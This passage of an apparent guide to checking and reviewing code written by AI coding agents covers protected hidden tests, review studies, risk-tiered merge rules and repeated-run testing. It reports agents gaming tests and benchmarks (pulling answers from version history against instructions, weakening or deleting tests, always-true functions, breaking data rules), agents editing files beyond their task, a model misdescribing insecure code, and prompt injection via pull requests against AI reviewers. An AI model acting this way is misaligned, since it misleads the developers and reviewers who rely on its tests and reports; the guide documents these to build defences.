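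Visible tests are also a weak safeguard when nobody is trying to cheat. Kadam's repair loop kept a revision only if it passed the example tests, but on three of the four models, the final programs passed the hidden HumanEval+ tests less often than single-attempt programs, by 5 to 10 percentage points. As with Kadam's other techniques, this drop did not appear on newer contest problems.

Agents can find benchmark answers in unintended places. According to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026), agents on the SusVibes benchmark recovered the official repairs from the project's version history despite explicit instructions not to, so the company added a module to detect this and correct the scores. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, Not Reasoning*, reports that newer agents also found answers left in their workspace or reproduced published repairs from memory. The first results for Claude Opus 4.8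 looked especially strong, but after corrections for cheating and scoring errors, the newly tested combinations ranked in the upper middle. Uncorrected security scores may therefore be too high.

Memorized code can also lower a model's score. Wu, Ge and colleagues removed version histories and cut off network access, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability.

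### Keeping tests out of the agent's reach

The most direct remedy is to keep some tests where the agent can neither read nor change them. Wu, Ge and colleagues started a fresh container, copied in only the files the agent was allowed to edit, then built the program and ran the hidden tests there. A team can do something similar in CI by taking the tests from a protected copy instead of the agent's pull request. The agent can still work with visible tests.

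Hidden tests lose some of their value each time the agent receives their results. If CI returns the full error message, the agent learns the input and the expected answer and can special-case them. A team can return only the name of the rule that failed, although this makes genuine fixes harder. The team can also generate new data for every run. If the ownership test creates two random customers and a randomly named invoice each time, the two-line shortcut above no longer works.

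The visible tests need protection too, because an agent can weaken them in the same pull request as the code. Some changes are legitimate. For example, the ownership test has to change if the shop decides that accountants may read their clients' invoices. A person should therefore approve every change to a test, and CI can enforce this by blocking the merge until someone does. Deleted assertions, new skip markers, altered expected results and changes to test data deserve the closest look. Removing `1042.pdf` from the test folder, for instance, can make a useful test always fail, which may tempt the agent or a hurried colleague to delete the test.

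## Reviewing a change and deciding whether to merge it

After the tests and scans have run, someone has to decide whether to merge the pull request into the shared code. According to *From Preventive to Reactive*, a study of 15 software engineers, developers who use coding assistants now think about security more when reviewing code than when writing it. A rushed review may therefore mean that nobody considers security at all.

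### Reviewing the invoice change

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a feature that lets customers download their invoices. The agent's pull request contains the new function, a link on the account page, two tests, an additional package and an edit to the CI settings. The function uses `send_from_directory` but doesn't check who owns the invoice. The tests pass and the scanner raises no alert.

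The reviewer should first ask whether the change solves the right problem. They should read the original request before the diff and note what the code must do and what it must not allow, such as "Customers can download their own invoices and nobody else's." A reviewer with this note will look for a check that the invoice belongs to the current user, and will notice if it is missing.

Next, the reviewer checks whether each changed file belongs in the change. The link and the tests belong, but the package and the CI edit need a reason, because the invoices already exist as files and CI wasn't part of the request. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security non-profit, warns that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss such extras. It calls this the most common way reviews of agents' work fail, though it gives no figures. The developer can remove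 the extras or submit them separately.

The reviewer then decides which parts to read closely. The link needs only a glance, but the function needs more time because it takes a file name from a stranger and returns personal data. The CI settings, if they stay in the change, also need more time because the CI server runs them automatically and often has access to passwords.

Finally, the reviewer checks what the tests and scans did not cover. One test checks that a logged-in customer receives an invoice, and the other that a visitor who hasn't logged in is refused. Neither test covers a customer requesting another customer's invoice, and no standard scanner rule covers ownership. Only the reviewer's reading has checked ownership, so the reviewer sends the change back and asks for the missing comparison and a test with two customers.

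The developer who submitted the change should be able to explain it. If the only reason for the new package is that the agent added it, nobody has decided that the shop needs it.

### How well developers judge assisted code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known evidence that people overrate code written by language models. In the study, 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, worked on a series of short security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and the other 14 could not. Both groups could search the web.

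In one task, similar to the path traversal in the invoice function, participants had to write a Python function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`. Four of the 33 people with the assistant wrote a secure version, compared with four of the 14 without it. The assistant's code often checked only that the path began with `/safedir`, which lets `/safedir/../etc/passwd` through. In another task, 36% of the assisted group wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others.

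On all five tasks the researchers analysed, the assisted group rated its answers as more secure on average than the other group rated its own. People who had written insecure code also trusted the assistant more than those who had written secure code.

The result on confidence has held up better than the result on security. The statistics are weaker than the abstract's claim that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". After adjusting for participants' backgrounds and the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant effect of the assistant on security in any of the five tasks. Over all tasks together, the effect just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

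Later experiments did not confirm that assistants make code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 freelance developers on Upwork to build the login and link-management parts of a small Flask application. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third the paid version and a third no AI. The researchers scored each program on five kinds of vulnerability and found no significant difference between the groups. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and Gemini did not make up for a lack of experience. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of the tool, but perhaps not a small one.

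Jost and colleagues also summarise two smaller studies. In one study of 58 students, those with an OpenAI model produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without it. In the other, 25 students and professionals wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot on a hard task, but the tool made no difference on an easier one.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports an experiment in which 44 professional developers worked both with and without Copilot. They knew the researchers would assess security. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure program either way, and many didn't realise theirs was insecure.

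Together, these experiments suggest that developers often miss security flaws whether or not they use an assistant. The experiments tested people writing short programs with older tools, so they don't show how well a colleague would review an agent's pull request. But they are a good reason to review code even when its author is confident in it.

### How code review changed at one company

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of reviewers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen because they review a lot of code, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The paper doesn't name the company, but all four researchers worked at Microsoft during the study.

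Of the 322 respondents who answered the question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. Interviewees said the shift happened because AI tools now catch many small mistakes before a person looks, and because there is too much code to read every line.

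| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Reviewers felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
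| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

*Answers from the survey by Newman and colleagues; the remaining respondents saw no change*

The volume of changes adds to these problems. Of respondents, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews, and 22% said it had become easier. The same share who found it harder, 56%, felt more mentally drained by reviewing than before. Interviewees described authors who hadn't read their own code and passed review comments straight to an agent. One complained that this left "zero responsibility on the authors". Reviewers also used to save time by reading a careful colleague's code less closely, but now they can't tell how much of it the colleague has checked.

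Some things got worse, but descriptions of changes improved, perhaps because agents write one for every change. Interviewees said that authors ignored comments and repeated mistakes more often, but survey respondents reported that both happened slightly less often. The interviewees were mostly senior people with heavy review loads, so they may see more of the difficult cases.

These are self-reports from one company that encourages AI use, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Developers who struggle with reviews may have been more willing to respond. Still, the changes in size and thoroughness are large, and they fit Wu and colleagues' finding that more than half of agent users have trouble reviewing large changes.

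### Strategies that reviewers found helpful

Newman and colleagues asked which practices respondents had used or seen at work, and which two had helped most.

| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
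| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, with a passing build, before review | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| The team holds training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

*Selected answers from the survey by Newman and colleagues*

Common practices have an advantage in the last column because respondents apparently chose only among those they had encountered. Roughly four-fifths of the people who had encountered training put it in their top two, even though it looks weak in the table. This doesn't prove that training works best, because respondents who had seen only one or two practices had little to choose from, and nobody measured whether any of the practices led to fewer faults.

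The researchers' main recommendation is that authors go through rounds of AI review before a colleague sees the change. The author then deals with the small faults and the false alarms, and may understand the code better afterwards. They also advise companies to:

- assign reviewers only when a change is ready to merge
- count reviewing in performance evaluations
- pay a team to maintain the instructions for AI reviewers
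- stop judging developers by how many changes they merge

They would like review tools to show the author's intent, mark which parts an agent wrote and point out risky code. But they warn that highlighting some lines can make reviewers less likely to find faults in the others. The invoice function is missing an ownership check, which a tool can't highlight, so highlighting other lines could make reviewers more likely to overlook the problem.

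### Reviews written by AI

An AI reviewer is a model that reads a pull request and comments on it. Most respondents at the company had used AI for reviewing. Some 78% of those asked said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster.

Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers are more inclined to try AI, but a single survey can't establish whether the difficulty or the AI use came first. Reviewers can also fall behind if AI speeds up each review but the number of reviews grows faster. Of the respondents, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least that often that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient.

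*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 popular Python projects and counted how many somebody had marked as resolved.

| AI reviewer | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

*Results from Cynthia and colleagues*

These rates don't show how often the comments were right. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, to clear the list. The tools also comment on different things, which makes their rates harder to compare, because a suggestion to reword a code comment is easier to accept than a claim that the program is broken. Among resolved comments, 88% of Cursor's and 89% of Codex's concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which were more often about documentation or alternative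 ways to write the code.

Only about 7% of the unresolved comments received any reply. The researchers read 470 of these discussions. In 114, the developer had accepted the advice and simply not marked it as resolved. In 112, the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 the comment was wrong. (The paper also states that core developers rejected over 72% of comments because of intentional design decisions. Its own table shows something else, that core developers wrote 72% of the replies in that category.)

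Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that didn't. The length and clarity of a comment made little difference. A statistical model that combined all the measured features predicted whether developers would act on a comment only slightly better than chance, so the outcome depends mostly on factors the study didn't measure. A ready-made change may also be a sign that the problem was easy to fix.

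The most useful result for the shop is how often decisions were intentional. An AI reviewer that hasn't been given the ownership rule can't report that the invoice function breaks it, and may flag code that follows some other unwritten rule. The project's context file can help here too. An AI reviewer also reads text that an outsider may have written, and it often runs on a CI server that holds passwords. OWASP warns that hidden instructions in a pull request could make it reveal those passwords, so it should run without access to any secrets it doesn't need.

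### Why reviews become shallow

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to explain how these pressures work together. They sampled 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review, used a language model to label the claims in them, and built a causal theory from the labels by hand. The theory has 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

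Three factors make reviews worse. People start to skim as the number of changes grows. Generated code looks polished, which makes reviewers less careful. It also often comes without a rationale, so the reviewer has to work out what the code was meant to do before judging whether it does it.

Shallow reviews can lead to more shallow reviews, because a developer who skims a change learns little about the code and is less able to judge the next change. According to the theory, concentrating on design has a similar effect even when the reviewer is attentive, because nobody builds an understanding of the individual lines. The survey at Microsoft offers only weak support for this. In it, 43% of respondents said that reviewing had become less useful for maintaining their understanding of the code, and 38% disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance.

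The theory is best read as a list of hypotheses to test. Its sources are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools and some possibly written by language models. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as proposed and not validated.

An analysis of public GitHub projects shows why simple counts of reviews are hard to interpret. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. But 40% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, while 22% of human-written changes were examined only by their author. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if not.

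### The dispute over human review

OWASP's guidance requires a person to review and approve every AI-assisted change before it is merged, and doesn't accept an AI's approval as a substitute. The main reason is that a tool can't be held responsible for a fault, so each change needs a named developer who can. OWASP also notes that agents edit files outside their task and sometimes delete or weaken tests, and that tests written by the agent that wrote the code are not an independent check on it.

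Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, voted in August 2026 on rules for AI-assisted contributions. The winning text, *General Resolution* (2026), expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it. It encourages but doesn't require them to disclose their use of AI. It also doesn't require a second person to review the change, although Newman and colleagues list Debian alongside OWASP as requiring human review of all pull requests. A complete ban lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that a colleague who reviews a submission still has only the diff to judge it by.

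StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, takes the opposite position. Its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), published the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, along with one forbidding people to write code. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, had seen the team demonstrate this way of working.

McCarthy's argument starts from the models. Before late 2024, agents that worked for a long time accumulated errors until the program collapsed. With newer models, he writes, further work made programs more correct. The team still found that agents cheated on tests, for example by writing a function that always returned "true". It responded by replacing most of what a reviewer would do:

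1. People describe what users should be able to do in scenarios, which the team often keeps outside the code base so that the agent can't adapt the code to them.
2. The program runs against copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Drive. The copies allow thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real service.
3. A language model judges what share of the runs would have satisfied the user.

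This is a serious answer to the problem of agents that change their own tests, and it can check far more situations than a person reading code. But McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the results are as good as those of reviewed code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) also objects that if nobody has written or read the code, it is unclear who is responsible when it fails, and that existing regulation isn't prepared for this.

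The evidence for human review is also weaker than its supporters suggest. OWASP's guidance doesn't report how many faults reviewers find in agents' work, and the experiments with assistants show that developers overlook many. The best support comes from Firouzi and Ghafari's labelling of GPT-4o's programs, in which human reviewers found about 177 flaws that two analysers had missed. Those reviewers were researchers who knew which weakness to look for in each program, so a busy colleague would probably find fewer. None of these sources compares similar changes merged with and without human review.

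A scenario in which customer 7 requests customer 8's invoice would reveal the missing check in the invoice function, and would do so again after every later change. But somebody has to think of that scenario, just as a reviewer has to know the rule. A person reading the code may also notice something nobody thought to test, such as the unexplained package. A team with sensitive data and no large set of independent scenarios should therefore keep human review.

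### A merge rule tied to risk

A team can require human approval for every change but vary how much work that approval involves. OWASP asks for a responsible developer who has understood the change, and this doesn't always have to be a second person. For sensitive files, it asks for specific reviewers. Defra, the UK government's environment department, requires AI-written code to pass the same security checks as hand-written code and tells its teams to scan it for passwords and keys. The shop could combine this guidance in one rule with three levels.

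| Risk | Changes | Required before merging |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Page text, styling, user documentation | The build, tests and scan for secrets pass. The developer responsible has read the whole diff and approves it. |
| Medium | Ordinary program code | All of the above. No new alerts from the analyser rules that block merging. The developer has dealt with an AI reviewer's comments. A second developer approves. |
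| High | Logins, permissions, payments, personal data, new packages, build and CI settings, context files, changed or deleted tests | All of the above. The second developer knows the area. The description gives the reason for each sensitive edit. For access to data, a person has written a test of what the code must refuse. |

*Constructed example, based on the guidance from OWASP and Defra*

The riskiest file determines the level for the whole change. This gives developers a reason to keep changes small, since adding a new package to a pull request about page text would move the whole pull request to the high level. The developer who started the agent counts as the author, even if the agent submitted the pull request under its own account. Otherwise, that developer could serve as the second reviewer on their own pull request. Any new commit cancels earlier approvals, because an agent can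 keep editing after a person has approved the change.

Part of the rule can run automatically. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS assigns reviewers to parts of a project:

```
/shop/invoices/      @shop/billing
/shop/login/         @shop/security
/tests/              @shop/maintainers
/requirements.txt    @shop/maintainers
/.github/            @shop/platform
AGENTS.md            @shop/platform
```

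A CODEOWNERS file can, for example, assign a repository's invoice folder to the billing team and its `.github` folder to the platform team. If the repository requires code owners' approval, nobody can merge a change to the invoice folder until a member of the billing team approves it. The CODEOWNERS file can be in the `.github` folder, so an agent can't remove a reviewer without the platform team's approval.

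The invoice function is in the high level because it returns personal data. This rule blocks the agent's first pull request, which has no human-written test in which one customer requests another's invoice. The developer adds that test, it fails, and the agent adds the ownership check. The developer also removes the package and the CI edit, which nobody could justify. A member of the billing team then reads the function and the test and approves the change.

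Practitioners disagree about whether such rules slow a team down. Agarwal and colleagues propose that strict review of every change causes delays, while a rule based on risk reduces them. Nobody has tested this yet, but a team can check it by comparing waiting times for changes before and after it introduces the rule.

The weak point is that the rule can put a change in the wrong level. Code for a new page of monthly statistics might read the invoice table but be in a folder that the CODEOWNERS file doesn't list, so the rule would treat it as ordinary code. The shop could add a CI check that raises any change mentioning the `Invoice` table to the high level. Reviewers should also be free to raise the level, but lowering it should require approval from someone other than the author.

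## Checking a tool whose output is random and whose workings are hidden

Once a model has written the invoice function, the function is ordinary code. It handles the same request the same way every time, so developers can test, scan and read it as they would a colleague's code.

A claim about the tool needs different evidence from a claim about one program. For example, "Our context file makes the agent check who owns an invoice" is a claim about every program the agent might write with that file. One program that contains the check is weak support, since the next run could leave it out. Developers have to run the agent repeatedly and count how often the check appears.

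### Where the randomness comes from

Before each token, a model gives every token it knows a score, z. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here p_i is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens.

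Suppose the model has written `return send_` in the invoice function. If the next token is `from`, the model will probably write `send_from_directory`. If it is `file`, the result is `send_file` and probably the path traversal. The table gives these tokens the scores that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses to illustrate the formula.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
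| `from` | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| `file` | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| A third token | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| A fourth token | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

*Constructed example; probabilities calculated with the formula*

At a temperature of 1, one run in five would take the unsafe route, although the model scores the safe one higher.

Hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A user's token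 scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

In experiments at temperature 0, Lunghi and colleagues got identical output every time from the model on their own server, but not from the two they reached over the internet.

A team that runs its own model can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that fixes the order of the calculations but runs about 34% slower on average. This makes runs repeatable but doesn't make the tool reliable. A model that omits the ownership check will now omit it every time, and a slightly different prompt may still produce a different program. Setting the temperature to 0 can also make results worse, and *Validating Formal Specifications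 with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that some models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature at all.

### How much identical runs differ

On short tasks, the differences can be trivial. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 produced between 3 and 10 different outputs when given the same request 50 times. The outputs differed only in details such as variable names, spacing and comments.

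Agents vary more, because each step builds on the previous ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two agent programs, at two temperatures each, on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated every combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Temperature 0 did not reliably narrow this gap, and it cut one model's average score from 31% to 20%.

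For example, in one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent had to add a method to Django's Paginator class. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, but then the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. One run searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

A model's average score hides much of this variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran an agent with Claude Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent solved 24 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five runs.

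| Agent's model | Average run | At least one of five runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |

*Share of tasks solved. The top two rows come from Bjarnason and colleagues, the last from A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation; the tasks differ, so the rows don't rank the models*

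The variation tends to be concentrated in certain tasks, so a team that looks only at the overall score could wrongly conclude that its tool is stable. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration five times, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

Newer models may vary less from run to run, but the evidence is limited. *EvoWeb* (2026) had agents carry out ten successive requests on each of 32 web applications, and repeated the whole test three times for some models. Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

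These measurements mostly concern whether code works. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) points out that earlier security studies hadn't examined whether a model repeats the same vulnerabilities or whether they vary from sample to sample. Checking this requires generating more than one program per task.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent includes the ownership check in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of three runs includes it is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. The chance that all three do is 0.9³, or 72.9%. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs.

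A team can benefit from the 99.9% if it generates several drafts and can recognise a good one, as best-of-n tries to do. But most teams merge whatever a single run produces, so they need every run to succeed. If the shop has the agent write 20 functions that each need an ownership check, the chance that all 20 have one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

An agent that completes 60 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. If an agent fails with probability p, it gets through 60 runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is about 5% when p = 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

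Comparing two versions takes more runs, because both results are uncertain. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs of each version is:

```
n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²
```

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Failure rate rises from 5% to | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 30 |
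| 20% | about 70 |
| 10% | about 430 |
| 6% | about 8,200 |

*Calculated with the formula above, assuming independent runs*

A small team can therefore expect to notice if the tool gets much worse, but not if it gets slightly worse. Even a doubling of the failure rate is easy to miss in the 10 or 20 runs a developer might try in an afternoon.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, show that comparing agents on a few runs can be misleading. They had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, then scored the results on a million flights the agents never saw. They combined three agents with two models and ran each combination 52 times. Scores from two runs of the same combination typically differed more than the average scores of the six combinations did. When they compared two agents on the same model by the average of three runs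 each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

In the same experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on data meant only for evaluation. The seven highest scores all came from these ten, so anyone who kept the top-scoring program would have kept one that broke the rules. With those runs excluded, keeping the best of three attempts reliably improved the result. A few runs can therefore be enough to get a better program, even when they are far too few to choose between tools. The task was unusual, with a continuous score and a lot of room for improvement, so the exact numbers won't apply to web functions.

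Repeating one task also can't replace testing more tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 78% of the variation in Claude Sonnet's scores came from differences between tasks. Khatri estimated that detecting a ten-point effect of context files would take 120 to 200 tasks. To answer a general question such as "Is the new model better for us?", a team should add tasks before it adds repeats. If the team has a narrower question, such as whether the agent checks who owns an invoice, it should repeat the tasks that need that check.

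### What users can't see

Repeated runs matter even more because developers have little other evidence to rely on. Companies rarely publish their training data, so developers usually can't look up whether a model learned to write invoice downloads from a careful project or a faulty tutorial. They also can't see why it used `send_file` instead of `send_from_directory`.

Developers can ask the model about its code, but the answer is also generated text and can be wrong in the same way. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The model produced payment code that had passwords written into it, read user data insecurely and wasn't valid PHP. Its response still described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". An explanation can still give a reviewer something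 to look for. If it mentions an ownership check, the reviewer can see whether the code has one.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether irrelevant words in a prompt change how secure DeepSeek-R1's code is. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It sent each combination to the model five times and had another language model rate the security of the answers. Without such a description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

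The 27.2% figure deserves some caution because it rests on only 250 programs, and with 121 descriptions to choose from, a few would stand out by chance. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. Mentioning an industrial control system might also change the code for reasons unrelated to Tibet. The rating model agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 programs, which is good, but its error rate is still about as large as the effect. The pattern across several politically sensitive subjects is more convincing than any one figure. A model's developers would have had little reason to test for it. DeepSeek has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

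CrowdStrike had the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and still couldn't establish the cause. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate these subjects with bad behaviour in general, but didn't test this.

Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, may eventually help with such questions. Researchers can already find internal patterns that correspond to some concepts, and strengthen or weaken them to see how the output changes. This can reveal problems to test for. But these methods can't yet fully explain why a model wrote a particular line, or show that it will never write an insecure one. They also usually require access to the model's weights, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

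### When the tool changes without notice

A coding agent's behaviour depends on the model, the provider's servers and the harness, which is the program that assembles the model's input and carries out its commands. Any of the three can change without a change in the product's name.

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes, none of which changed the model itself.

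| Period in 2026 | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Faster answers, but users found them less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | The agent became forgetful and repeated itself |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

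*From Anthropic's account*

Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. The bug got past code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. The company had tested the length instruction for several weeks and found the 3% drop only later, with a broader set of evaluations. A customer would have had almost no chance of measuring that drop. If the 3% means a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67%, detecting it would take about 3,800 runs of each version, by the formula above.

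Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API with their own harness were not affected. But server faults can also make a model's answers worse. InfoQ (2025) reports that three overlapping infrastructure faults did this to Claude in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which pinning the model version would not have prevented.

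Complaints are a poor measure of change, however. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes an investigation into reports that the company's Codex agent was getting worse, which found no single large cause. It found several smaller problems: some older hardware performed slightly worse, the agent lost accuracy each time it summarised a long conversation to save space, and a bug in fewer than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Chance alone would also produce complaints. If an unchanged agent succeeds 90% of the time and 10,000 people each give it five tasks, about 86 of them will see three or more failures and have good reason to think that something broke.

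Harnesses change often, and the changes don't necessarily improve them. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) followed five open-source harnesses, which averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks using the same model. Later releases did not solve a significantly larger share of the tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to judge any one release, but the rise in token use is clear. Every example of lower quality they document had passed the project's automated checks. Qwen Code can also install updates without asking, so a developer may not know that the agent has changed.

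### A test routine for the shop

The shop can treat its model, harness, prompts and context file as parts of the software that need regression tests, which check that something still works after a change.

1. **Fix what can be fixed.** The developers choose a dated model version where the provider offers one, turn off automatic updates of the agent, and keep prompts and context files under version control.
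2. **Collect private tasks.** They take perhaps 30 tasks from the project's own history, including the invoice download. Each has hidden tests, which for private data include a request the code must refuse. Keeping the tasks private makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers.
3. **Run each task several times.** Every run starts from a fresh copy of the project. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises, the team stores the result of each attempt next to its task, so that it can later see which tasks are unstable.
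4. **Repeat after every change.** A new model, a new version of the agent or an edited context file each call for another round. An occasional round when nothing seems to have changed can reveal changes on the provider's side.
5. **Record which version wrote what.** Each commit names the model, the version of the agent and the version of the context file.

With five runs per task, a round has 150 runs. At Gloaguen and colleagues' costs of $0.32 to $1.30 per task, a round would cost about $50 to $195, though costs for newer models will differ. Comparing two such rounds could detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to about 15%. Detecting a doubling would take 430 runs per version, which would cost roughly $140 to $560 for each. That is a lot to spend on testing every prompt edit, but not on choosing the tool that will write half of the shop's code.

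The shop should track cost along with quality. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that, at list prices, the same job on the same model would cost $0.08 through one harness and $1.86 through another, mostly because the provider could reuse more repeated input with the first.

Some results will look alarming by chance. If each of the 30 tasks succeeds 90% of the time, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them fails in three or more of its five runs. The developers should run a suspicious task again, perhaps 20 times with each version, before they conclude that the new version is worse. They should compare the versions using only these new runs, because they picked the task for its poor results in the earlier ones.

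Developers can test a change to the context file in the same way. After finding the harmful length limit, Anthropic decided to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's built-in instructions and to keep testing the effect of removing single lines. The shop could do this on a small scale by running its invoice tasks with and without the line "Customers may read only their own invoices". If the agent includes the ownership check equally often either way, the line may have no effect, or the tasks may already reveal the rule.

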